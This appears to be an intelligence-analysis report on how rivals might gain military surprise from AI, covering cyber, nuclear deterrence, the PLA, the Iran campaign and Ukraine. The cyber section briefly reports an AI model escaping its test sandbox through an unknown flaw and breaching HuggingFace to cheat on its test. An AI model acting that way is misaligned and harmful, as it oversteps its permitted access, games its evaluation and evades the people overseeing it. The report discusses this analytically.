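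The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't by itself break any code in use. It concerns how computing time grows as problems get very large, and a method that is faster on very large problems can still be too slow at the sizes used in practice. Mathematicians have had factoring methods that take less than exponential time for decades, and people kept using codes based on factoring by choosing larger numbers. The refutation is a better reason to doubt other assumptions about which problems are hard, including those behind newer codes.

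A foreign intelligence service would have little chance of seeing a rival's codebreaking discovery directly. It might see the rival recording huge amounts of encrypted traffic that the rival can't yet read, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". But a state that only hoped for a breakthrough would do this too, so the recording is weak evidence that the rival has made one.

### Cyber operations and the Mythos models

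A cyberattacker can also skip most of the steps, because it can practice on copies of the target's software and needs no production line. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, compared AI agents with people at offensive operations and had to use a realistic setting because simpler ones had become too easy for the agents. The best American models also completed most of the simulated network attack that British and American government testers used to test Kimi K3.

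In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was close. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Axios called Anthropic's Mythos the world's most dangerous model for cyberattacks, with OpenAI close behind, and reported that Chinese and Japanese developers had caught up faster than intelligence agencies expected. About two weeks before the warning, the US Commerce Department had put export controls on Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, and Anthropic had responded by shutting off everyone's access. The company introduced newer versions of both in November.

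The joint statement is better evidence than the Axios ranking, which gives no test results. In the statement, five governments that rarely warn the public together agreed on a timescale of months. However, they were also urging company boards to spend more on defense, which gave them a reason to sound urgent, and they predicted that an ability would emerge without predicting an attack.

An AI model has already broken into a real company's network, according to Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*. The model escaped its sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw, then breached HuggingFace, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on its test. HuggingFace noticed almost instantly, with the help of its own AI agents. A military attacker would need to stay hidden for much longer, perhaps for months before a war.

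The extreme case is a "splendid first cyber strike", which would find and exploit the enemy's weaknesses so well that the enemy couldn't strike back in cyberspace. Mitre (2025) used the term in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee that drew on a paper written with a RAND colleague, Joel Predd. The testimony gives the strike as an example of a "wonder weapon", a decisive weapon that emerges suddenly and gives its owner a first-mover advantage. Mitre also asked the senators what they would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million of the world's best programmers.

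Even a million programmers could rehearse an attack only against copies of the enemy's software, not against the enemy's whole network as it would be on the day of the attack. A routine update might remove the flaw they were counting on, and some important systems may be disconnected from outside networks. A very damaging first strike therefore seems much more likely than one that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate.

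### RAND's four competitions

Mitre contrasts wonder weapons with "systemic shifts", in which AI changes the balance between militaries without any single decisive weapon. The RAND paper *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) divides this broader change into four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense.

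Their most surprising argument is that AI favors quantity. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* explains that they use the Lanchester Square Law, a model of attrition from the First World War. Suppose that two air forces of *A* and *B* aircraft meet, and every aircraft can fire at any enemy. If one aircraft on the first side destroys enemies at rate *a*, and one on the second side at rate *b*, the losses are

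d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*.

The quantity *aA*² − *bB*² therefore stays constant throughout the battle. A side's strength is its lethality times the square of its numbers, and the stronger side wins. For example, 300 fighters that are each nine times as lethal as a cheap drone have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000. A force of 950 drones has a strength of 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

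In 1945, Germany's Me 262 jet was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51 Mustang. The RAND team thinks this is about the largest advantage in quality anyone could hope for against a sophisticated opponent, and a threefold advantage in numbers cancels it. Large fleets used to be expensive because every aircraft needed a trained pilot. But a Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 would, so three of the robotic fighters would cost about 64% as much as one J-20.

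By the same equations, the drones would lose if they arrived in two waves of 475. The fighters would destroy both waves and have about 200 aircraft left. The drones therefore need enough range and coordination to arrive together, and AI would have to help them do so under jamming and enemy fire.

A foreign intelligence service could watch for factories that build robotic aircraft, but it might see few flights, because a military could store the aircraft for years and test one occasionally. Human pilots have to fly constantly to stay in practice. Less powerful actors have this option too. Scharre (2026) argues that affordable drones and AI are giving smaller states and armed groups more military power than their size would suggest, and calls the conflict with Iran the United States' first experience of this.

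AI can help militaries find hidden forces by combining satellite images, radar and intercepted signals faster than any human analyst. A RAND paper predicts that AI will also help forces hide. It describes "fog of war machines", AI systems that would coordinate decoys, send fake radio traffic and move troops when no satellite was overhead. The side searching for them would then have to work out which of a huge number of combinations of real and false signals fits the evidence.

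Part of their argument is that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. The argument has lost some force since October 2026, because the new 3-SAT method removes a reason to think that the worst cases must take exponential time, although it doesn't make NP-hard problems easy. The other part still holds, because no algorithm can analyze information that sensors never collected.

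James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, guesses that better surveillance and targeting would favor defenders on land, since attackers have to cross open ground. But if China got better AI targeting before the United States did, it might be able to disable more American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. American missiles and aircraft in the western Pacific are already vulnerable.

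The RAND team expects military command to be run neither by a single AI general nor by swarms that make all their own decisions. Headquarters and forward units each know things the other doesn't, and AI makes both more capable without removing that difference. Armies would therefore have good reason to keep mission command, in which senior officers set the aims and local units decide how to achieve them. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* expects a bigger change at headquarters, where smaller staffs using AI could make decisions in minutes that used to take days. The two views are compatible, since a small headquarters can still delegate decisions to local units.

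The RAND paper is fairly optimistic about cyber defense. An attacker needs only one flaw in millions of lines of code, but AI could help programmers write code with far fewer flaws. However, attackers can also target the defenders' AI, and someone who took control of it might reach the whole network. The Irregular Warfare Initiative expects AI to help attackers in the short term and defenders in the long term. That seems likely, because attackers can use a new model immediately while governments and companies take years to replace old software. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, thinks there is no single answer to whether AI favors attackers or defenders, because their goals vary so much.

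### Planning traps

Militaries already use AI in planning. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran, and AI tools helped them combine intelligence, rank targets and put together strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Those tools sped up familiar work, but Pruet and colleagues consider the stranger possibility that AI could let one side plan so far ahead that the other can't see what is coming.

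A planner's horizon is the number of successive decisions whose consequences the planner can reliably work out. A trap is a move that looks attractive until the planner looks far enough ahead. For example, an army might be able to move its supplies to a port nearer the front. This helps for four moves, but on the fifth the enemy cuts the only road out. A staff that can see only four moves ahead would move the supplies, while one that can see five would recognize the trap. A small improvement in planning can therefore have a sudden, large effect. Setting a trap may also do little harm to the side that sets it if the enemy ignores it, so the side with the longer horizon can keep setting them.

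Planning further ahead takes much more computing. With ten options at every step, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five decisions and a million of six, so checking them all takes about ten times as much computing for each added step, although a good model could exclude the hopeless ones. War also involves secrets and accidents that no amount of computing removes. Fearon points out that AI could not predict the direction of an attack if a general chose it by flipping a coin.

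Payne's simulated nuclear crises offer a little evidence on surprise. Opponents de-escalated after 2 of GPT-5.2's 7 turns of nuclear use, compared with 2 of 21 for Claude and Gemini together. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's attacks may have worked better because it had been so restrained before. Seven turns are too few to be sure, and they don't show that GPT-5.2 had planned its restraint to mislead opponents. Across all three models, nuclear use tended to gain territory, but opponents backed down only 14% of the time, so even complete surprise may not make an enemy give in.

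A planning tool would leave few physical traces, so analysts might learn more from exercises, particularly if the side using AI kept winning in ways experienced officers had not foreseen.

### Finding submarines

The second-strike forces of the United States, Britain, France and Russia all depend on the difficulty of finding their nuclear-missile submarines. Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if, by 2030, AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040, the science would then be where people might otherwise have expected it to be in 2130. The US Navy plans to keep its new Columbia-class submarines until late in this century. Before the last of the twelve first deployed, the science would already be fifty years ahead of where the Navy might have expected it to be by the time the submarines retire.

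The example is a thought experiment, not a forecast, and it depends on several strong assumptions. Research has to become ten times faster by 2030 and stay that fast for a decade. There also has to be a century's worth of useful discoveries left to make, with no physical limit preventing them. Most importantly, AI has to speed up every part of the research equally, including building the sensors and testing them at sea.

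The last assumption matters a lot. If a share *s* of the work continues at the old pace and the rest goes ten times as fast, overall research speeds up by a factor of 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/10).

| Share of the work that AI cannot speed up | Progress from 2030 to 2040, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 10% | 53 |
| 25% | 31 |
| 50% | 18 |

If half the work were building and sea trials, the science in 2040 would be roughly where people would otherwise have expected it to be in 2048. That would still disrupt naval planning, since a submarine designed today has to stay hidden for decades, but it would leave much more time to respond.

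Researchers are already using AI to pick out the faint magnetic signal of a metal hull from background noise. AI might also help them discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea. Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough in such materials. Even with a breakthrough, range would be limited, because a hull's magnetic field weakens with roughly the cube of the distance, so a detector a thousand times as sensitive would reach only about ten times as far.

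A navy would probably need a great many detectors to search an ocean, and other countries could see it building and deploying them. They would have more trouble noticing an AI program that found submarines in recordings from existing sensors. Generous and colleagues list undersea identification among the problems whose answers are easy to check, but this is only partly true. A programmer can test the software on old recordings, but those contain only submarines that somebody detected or used for practice, so good results would be weak evidence that it could find the quietest boats.

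### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of the enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to provide either against a country that looks after its nuclear forces.

Nobody can test a disarming strike realistically. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same moment, and thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as intended. If there are 200 targets and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, it has only a 13% chance of destroying them all. At 99.9% per target, the chance rises to 82%. But to be 95% confident of a failure rate that low, the attacker would need about 3,000 realistic tests without a single failure, and it can't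 run even one against another country's submarines on patrol. It might also miss many targets at once because of a single mistaken assumption. An AI could run simulations instead, but Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether its forecasts were better than earlier ones or badly misleading.

The defender can also keep adding countermeasures, such as decoys, which are much cheaper than submarines. If submarines became easy to find in the oceans, Russia could keep its missile submarines in Lake Baikal, and the United States could use Lake Superior. Countries can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it feared American missile defenses. A government can cut its command systems off from outside networks to protect them from cyberattack. Even if a cyberattack on them succeeded,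 its effects would be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it with a physical strike.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment share Fearon's general view. They said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI could bring only limited dominance as long as second-strike forces survived.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) disagrees, and Pimpale's longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, argues that a disarming attack need not be perfect as long as the attacker avoids "unacceptable damage". This is a good reply to the calculation above. If the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 targets, two survive on average. If each survivor launched four warheads and missile defenses stopped nine in ten, fewer than one warhead would get through on average. But the attacker would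 have to trust two untested systems instead of one, and most governments would consider even one destroyed city unacceptable.

Generous and colleagues fear that a rival could use AI to find weaknesses in US nuclear forces faster than Washington could repair them. The United States began building the first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead usually take a decade. Generous and colleagues suggest preparing a variety of ways to retaliate, so that no single discovery could defeat them all, but warn that this could start an arms race. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed for a while. But many countermeasures are quick, such as keeping more bombers in the air, and the attacker would also need time to build and deploy whatever its AI had designed.

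*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a more radical position, the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect the first country with superintelligence to gain an overwhelming lead in research and industry. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, imagines robot factories making thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, and thinks the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. This could happen only if AI sped up testing and production almost as much as discovery. The recent mathematical results are not evidence either way. Automated factories would be better evidence, particularly if they began building other automated factories at a rapidly growing rate.

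Fearon has the stronger case about the United States, Russia and China. His argument depends on the defender having well-protected forces, so it is weaker for a country with a few dozen warheads and no submarines at sea. A sudden improvement in finding mobile launchers might threaten such a country years before it threatened a great power. Even a great power might act on a mistaken fear of a first strike, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

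### Looking for weapons nobody has thought of

Analysts can't list indicators for a weapon that nobody has imagined. Generous and colleagues note that American scientists could once use their own research to get a fair idea of what rivals might invent, since everyone depended on the same mathematics and had similar human limits. But Generous and colleagues know of no theory that predicts what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer might find, so they want the United States to run its own large-scale searches to learn which ideas a rival could come across. Mitre similarly urges the government to look for possible paths to a wonder weapon and to let military operators experiment with AI models.

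Los Alamos would benefit from this proposal, which includes a large computing center for the national laboratories. Generous and colleagues also guess that adversaries are already using AI, or soon will, to generate and evaluate tens of thousands of breakthroughs in military technology every week, but they give no evidence that anyone is doing so.

Still, the idea is sensible, and the searches would be cheap compared with most weapons programs. They would work best for codes and software, where the American team could confirm a discovery and begin repairing its own systems. They could also miss something that a rival found with different models or secret data. For physical weapons, a search would mostly produce ideas that might not work, but these could still help intelligence analysts. If analysts knew that a new kind of undersea detector was plausible, they could look for purchases of the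 materials it required and for ships running unusual trials.

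## Whether a rival can put AI to military use

A state with the world's best AI models can still get less military benefit from them than a rival gets from weaker ones. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's impact on armed forces depends less on the technology than on "the assimilation process", and that a force unable to absorb the technology can't benefit from it, however good it is.

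Danzig explained the difficulty at greater length in a July 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. When personal computers arrived at the law firm where he worked, people there thought they would be great for word processing. He thinks armed forces make the same mistake when they use AI only to help pilots or analysts do their old jobs better. A business that does this may lose to a start-up that reorganizes around the new technology. But a country doesn't create a second navy to compete with its first, so a military can carry on this way for years.

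Slow approval alone can cancel a lead in models. Suppose a rival's models are eight months behind, which is within the likely range for China at the end of 2026. If the leading state takes 18 months to approve a model for its military networks, its soldiers use AI that is 18 months old. If the rival takes three months, its soldiers use AI equivalent to a leading model from 11 months ago, which gives them the better tools. The three-month figure is invented, but 18 months is realistic. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that a single American security authorization can take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release, which would restore the American lead if the Pentagon met that deadline.

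### The parts of adoption

Military AI needs usable data. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) quotes an Army project manager who said in 2024 that the Army's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabeled. Kane and Chaudhry add that the Pentagon often can't train AI on data from its own operations, because its contracts leave the rights with the vendor.

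The AI also has to keep working under attack. Most military AI systems need a network connection, according to The Cipher Brief, and an enemy would try to cut it. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon gives access to its models only through the cloud, so the military can't build them into weapons or field equipment.

Training takes time even for simple systems. Ukrainian soldiers say a pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective with a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which the pilot flies by watching video from its camera. The US Army's new drone course lasts three weeks.

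Doctrine, the official guidance on how to fight, is harder to change. From 2014 the US Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, but it used the drones as extra sensors for the helicopter pilots and never worked out a new way of fighting. The Shadow took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in some weather that the Apache could. Some units went to war without their Shadows. Steckler, who served in one of the squadrons, says the Army named it the top aviation battalion in 2021 partly for its commitment to the pairing. The Army was still publishing papers praising the idea in 2024, months after announcing it would end the program. A foreign analyst who relied on awards and official papers would have thought the pairing was a success.

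Procurement can fail even with strong political backing. In 2023 the Pentagon promised that its Replicator program would deliver thousands of autonomous systems within two years. The program delivered hundreds, mostly Switchblade drones, which cost about $100,000 each and had performed poorly in Ukraine.

Commanders must trust AI about as much as it deserves. During fighting with Yemen's Houthi movement in 2024, an American warship captain postponed an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Too much trust can be worse. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries operating in a largely automatic mode shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet over Iraq, killing three aircrew.

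Finally, a military has to tolerate some failure if it wants to learn quickly. One Ukrainian soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." American officers have less reason to experiment, because promotion tends to reward those who avoid failure.

| Part of adoption | Sign to look for | How the sign could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Purchases of labeling and storage, contracts that give the military rights to its data | Nobody may use the data |
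| Networks that work under attack | Exercises in which units keep using AI despite jamming | The jamming may be unrealistically mild |
| Training | New schools, longer courses, careers for AI specialists | Graduates may go to unrelated jobs |
| Doctrine | New manuals, units reorganized around the system | Units may ignore the manuals |
| Procurement | Repeat orders, a permanent budget line | Politicians may be protecting jobs |
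| Commanders' trust | Lower ranks gain authority to act on AI advice | They may trust the AI too much |
| Tolerance of error | Failed projects end early, and their officers still win promotion | Budget cuts may have ended the projects |

Each of these signs is weak evidence by itself that a military has adopted a system, but several together, such as a permanent budget line, new manuals and regular exercises under jamming, would be good evidence.

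### What the Chinese military has bought

Public evidence about the PLA comes mostly from the early stages of procurement. The purchase requests that Probasco and colleagues studied show what the PLA wanted, but not whether it got anything that worked. Contract awards are better evidence because they show that the PLA chose a supplier. CSET found 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and research institutions with military ties won the most and made up eleven of the top fifteen suppliers.

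The Jamestown Foundation found dozens of PLA procurement documents over about six months in 2025 that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies had won most of the contracts, so an analyst who watched only the big state-owned suppliers would miss much of the PLA's work with language models. Still, the procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, so DeepSeek accounts for a tiny share of what the PLA buys.

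McFaul and Bresnick describe several requests in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training range that worked with DeepSeek and offered "intelligent attack". In August, another unit wanted DeepSeek for translation, answering questions and analyzing flight paths. Other requests were for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles, and for 16 export-controlled Nvidia chips to support research with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

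McFaul and Bresnick conclude that the PLA is "actively adopting" commercial language models, a stronger claim than these requests support. They admit that public documents don't support comprehensive claims about adoption. According to The Jerusalem Post, a Reuters investigation in October 2025 could not establish whether all the products in the tenders and patents existed.

A State Department spokesperson said that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations (Taipei Times, 2025). The PLA's use of DeepSeek's models doesn't prove this, because anyone can download them without the company's help.

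A senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who helped develop two Chinese fighter jets, said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in its research. Chinese military experts are less sure about using it in combat. Specialists at the PLA's artillery and air defense academy consider DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles. They found V3 reasoned less deeply and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. The Jamestown Foundation calls adoption "nascent", which fits the evidence. The PLA is experimenting widely, and some of its engineers use commercial models, but there is no public evidence that its combat units depend on them.

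### The air campaign against Iran

American use of AI in combat is much better documented. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US forces hit more than 2,000 targets within a week, 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, said that AI tools were helping his forces sift through data in seconds, and that people would always make the final decisions about what to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he didn't name the tools, but press reports identified them as the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the American company Palantir, and Anthropic's Claude, which works inside it.

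Claims about how much the tools helped are harder to check. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that older image-recognition AI had raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that Claude had raised it to 5,000. But the campaign hit about 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. If the official's figure is right, the military could process targets almost 15 times as fast as it struck them, so something else was limiting the campaign, perhaps aircraft, munitions or the supply of worthwhile targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that by July Cooper had told Washington the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

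The targeting's accuracy is also unclear. In 2024 tests by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Kane and Chaudhry say nobody outside the program knows whether Maven is now as accurate as the analysts. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence for advocates' claim that the technology made targeting more accurate or reduced harm.

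On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed 156 people, 120 of them children. O'Connor cites press reports that attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Kane and Chaudhry think the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, not a particular error by the AI. If they are right, better data would have done more to prevent the strike than a better model. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

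A foreign intelligence service could reasonably conclude that the United States had adopted AI for targeting. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that in March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it long-term status and is meant to secure its funding. But a few headquarters can run a targeting system, so its success is weak evidence that thousands of ordinary units could use AI well. The Pentagon missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects and has not publicly disclosed their status.

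### What Ukraine and Russia have learned

Ukraine and Russia each produce millions of unmanned systems a year, and most are FPV drones that depend heavily on a human pilot. Jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone, and AI's most useful contribution so far has been the modest one of keeping some drones flying toward a target the pilot has already chosen. A 2025 study that Steckler cites found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, although the strikes were still imprecise.

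The module that does this can cost as little as $300. If a drone costs $1,000 and 15% of drones get through, each drone that reaches its target costs the army about $6,700. Adding the module and raising the success rate to 75% lowers that to about $1,700. An army that learned this in combat would have good reason to fit the module to every drone it could.

Claims about fully autonomous swarms deserve more doubt. In January 2026, the head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance modules, called the state of swarming "overstated". This is fairly convincing because such a company would normally gain from exaggerating. Ukraine also trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, which suggests that its drones still needed human pilots.

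The war in Ukraine has changed how quickly both sides adopt new technology. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, but it can now do so in as little as two weeks. Even so, its leaders at first resisted FPV drones and drones controlled by fiber-optic cable, which can't be jammed, because they seemed too low-tech. This gave Russia an early advantage. Russian drones have also carried Nvidia processors bought through unofficial suppliers, which shows that a country can adopt AI that it can't make itself.

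Other countries can learn from the war in Ukraine without fighting in it. Iran's Shahed drone, which Russia has used heavily there, became the model for the American LUCAS drone. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract for LUCAS in the summer of 2025, and American forces were using it against Iran less than a year later. An intelligence service that tracked only big defense companies could easily have missed it. Foreign officers visiting the front, purchases of captured equipment and sudden changes to training would suggest that a country was learning from the war. China is reportedly already training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its AI.

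### Weapons from ordinary products

Some military surprises have no military program behind them. Civilian companies had designed, tested and manufactured the quadcopters that soldiers in Ukraine turned into weapons, and had sold them for aerial photography for years. The soldiers only had to buy them, attach a device to release a grenade, and practice. An intelligence service looking for a secret drone laboratory would have missed this capability because it came from products sold openly around the world.

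In *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, Cronin (2020) divides technological revolutions that affect state power into open and closed ones. Governments can keep a closed technology, such as nuclear weapons, largely to themselves. Anybody can buy an open technology and try new uses for it, so the inventor of a weapon may be a sergeant or a hobbyist whom no foreign service has reason to watch.

This makes it hard to estimate how many drones a rival could field. Chinese companies hold over 80% of the world market for commercial drones, so a count of military drone factories would miss most of China's capacity. The PLA has already asked to buy ordinary drones from the Chinese company DJI and robot dogs from Unitree. Open-weight language models pose a similar problem, since an army can download one that a company released for office work.

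Analysts can still look for signs of a new military use. Soldiers or volunteers may start buying a civilian product in bulk, repair shops may begin modifying it, and videos of the results may appear online. Opposing troops may put nets over their vehicles before any official report explains why. These signs tend to appear after the first use, so they are more useful for warning other countries than for warning the first victim. Governments could get earlier warning by giving their own soldiers popular civilian products and asking them to invent ways to attack a base.

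Jamming and better defenses may soon reduce the advantage, as they did with the first quadcopters. But a few months can be enough to affect a battle, and the buyer has risked very little money.

### Whether adoption is too slow to surprise anyone

A rival's adoption of military AI may not cause much surprise, because armies change slowly and in full view. The US Army took twelve years to settle on a new fitness test. Washington agreed to send Ukraine F-16 fighters in May 2023, but the first arrived in August 2024 and took several more months to have much effect. War would speed up budgets and approvals, but Steckler doubts that a country at war could quickly get batteries or chips it doesn't know how to make. A rival building a huge force of autonomous drones should therefore give some warning.

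Software can spread much faster. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026) reports that the Pentagon launched a platform for AI models 54 days after the order to build it. Within about six months it had 1.7 million users, over 42% of the defense workforce. These figures show that the military can give people access to AI quickly, but not that access makes them fight any better. Users had processed about 11 million documents, or roughly one per user per month, so many may barely have used the platform.

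The platform could still allow very fast changes later. Once soldiers have accounts, data connections and some training, the military can replace the underlying model without buying new equipment or holding an exercise. Adding Claude to Maven was such a change. If it really raised the number of targets from 1,000 to 5,000 a day, it did so without any change visible by satellite.

Widespread use can also make up for a weaker model. Suppose one army's excellent AI halves planning time, but only 5% of its units use it, so the army saves 2.5% of its total planning time. A rival's weaker AI cuts planning time by only a fifth, but 60% of its units use it, so the rival saves 12%. Aaron Estes, an executive at the security company Binary Defense, told The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", speed of deployment and access to operational data matter more than quality. Estes works for a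 vendor, but his argument is sound for routine work that many units do. It is much weaker for codebreaking, where one team with the best model might be enough.

Installing the platform is therefore often the slow, visible part of adoption, while the improvement that matters may arrive later in an update. If a rival has installed such a platform across its forces, analysts should assume the platform could be running the country's newest model within weeks, regardless of which model troops used in their last exercise.

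## How analysts turn evidence into an assessment

Most indicators of what a rival is doing with AI, such as a budget line or a new data center, are weak on their own because they could have several explanations. Analysts therefore need a way to combine them and to tell readers how sure to be. They list the possible explanations, work out what observable signs each would produce, collect and weigh evidence, state a probability, and revise it as more evidence arrives. The United States publishes its rules for this work, which makes American practice the easiest to study.

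### Rival explanations and their indicators

Suppose a satellite photographs a huge new data center in a remote province of a rival state. The government may be training a frontier model there in secret. A cloud company may have built it and not yet found many customers. Or the government may be bluffing to make foreigners think it has a secret program. Analysts should write down all three explanations before they look for more evidence, because people who start with one tend to notice evidence that fits it.

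In 2002, American analysts judged that Iraq was continuing its weapons of mass destruction programs. As Langan Riekhof and Lin note, the analysts knew that Saddam Hussein had used such weapons, had practiced deception, and had repeatedly obstructed UN inspectors. After the invasion, American forces found no such programs. Saddam could have obstructed the inspectors to hide weapons, but he could also have done it to keep neighboring countries believing he had weapons when he had none.

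The next step is to ask how likely each indicator would be under each explanation. The percentages in this table are invented.

| Indicator | Secret program | Cloud company | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The center draws a great deal of power | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Leading AI researchers stop publishing | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Many paying customers use the center | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Secret budgets include money for training a model | 80% | 5% | 5% |

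Heavy power use is equally likely with a real program, a cloud company or a bluff, so it doesn't help analysts choose between them. If leading researchers stopped publishing, that would make the cloud company a less likely explanation. It wouldn't help analysts distinguish a real program from a bluff, because a bluffing government would also tell its researchers to stop publishing. Only the secret budget distinguishes those two, so collectors should put a lot of effort into it, even though power lines are much easier to photograph.

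### What each kind of source can show

| Source | Beliefs | Military applications | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sources | What leaders say in private, and whom they trust | What a laboratory is trying to build, and what has failed | Whether officers use a system or ignore it |
| Intercepted messages | Instructions to officials, questions from leaders | Engineers' discussions, signals from prototypes | Orders to units, complaints about faulty software |
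| Satellite images | Very little, apart from moves such as burying data centers | Test ranges, new factories, ships on unusual trials | Exercises and new equipment, but not software updates |
| Open sources | Speeches, published budgets, military journals | Scientific papers, patents, purchase requests | Manuals, contracts, soldiers' videos |

Human sources are the best way to learn what a leader believes, but only if somebody asks them the right questions. At the CIA, case officers recruit and handle these sources. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former case officer, doubts that the average officer would notice a valuable remark about extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips. Mulligan wants every officer to have basic training in AI and an up-to-date list of what analysts need to know, from the evasion of export controls to incidents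 in which developers lost control of a model. Officers may also need a different approach to recruiting, because an appeal to help the West beat China would not persuade the AI researchers who worry more about the technology than about which country wins.

AI also makes it easier to fake intelligence from human sources. An agent who has lost access to secrets can give a language model on a private computer some old reports and the names of colleagues, and ask for a plausible new report. Forging photographs and documents used to require an intelligence agency's help, but now anyone can do it. Cameras and facial recognition make it harder to meet real agents. An AI system could notice an officer brushing past a stranger and identify the stranger within moments. It would have more trouble spotting a memory card glued inside a discarded paper cup, because litter is so common.

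Mulligan still expects human sources to become more valuable, because fakes will flood the other channels and a case officer can test an agent's reliability over years. This is a good argument for relying on agents who proved themselves before convincing fakes were easy to make, but a weaker one for relying on new agents.

Intercepted messages are useful because the speakers usually aren't trying to influence foreigners. But a careful government can encrypt its messages or discuss its most sensitive plans only in person. Satellites are better for detecting physical changes, especially when analysts can compare many pictures of the same place.

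Open-source intelligence uses public or commercially available material. CSIS's *Intelligence in a Transparent World* observes that such information is cheap to acquire but expensive to process, and that true secrets are now much rarer. Reading this material may not be enough. Langan Riekhof and Lin think DeepSeek's R1 surprised Washington because officials seldom talked to the researchers in universities and companies who had a more accurate picture of Chinese AI. According to ExecutiveGov, a US standard now sets out how agencies should cite open and commercial material, including the output of AI-backed services. These citations should help readers notice when two reports rely on the same web page.

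Leaders' speeches are the most disputed kind of open source. Bick and Potter (2026) argue in *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order* that American analysts have given them too little weight. Vladimir Putin had complained about Ukraine's westward drift for years, and in the summer of 2021 he published a long essay on the unity of Russians and Ukrainians. US intelligence concluded that he was preparing a large assault only after it obtained specific information about his plans. In the 2010s, many analysts also dismissed Chinese leaders' calls for self-reliance in chips and AI as unrealistic, but Chinese companies later made advanced 7-nanometer chips.

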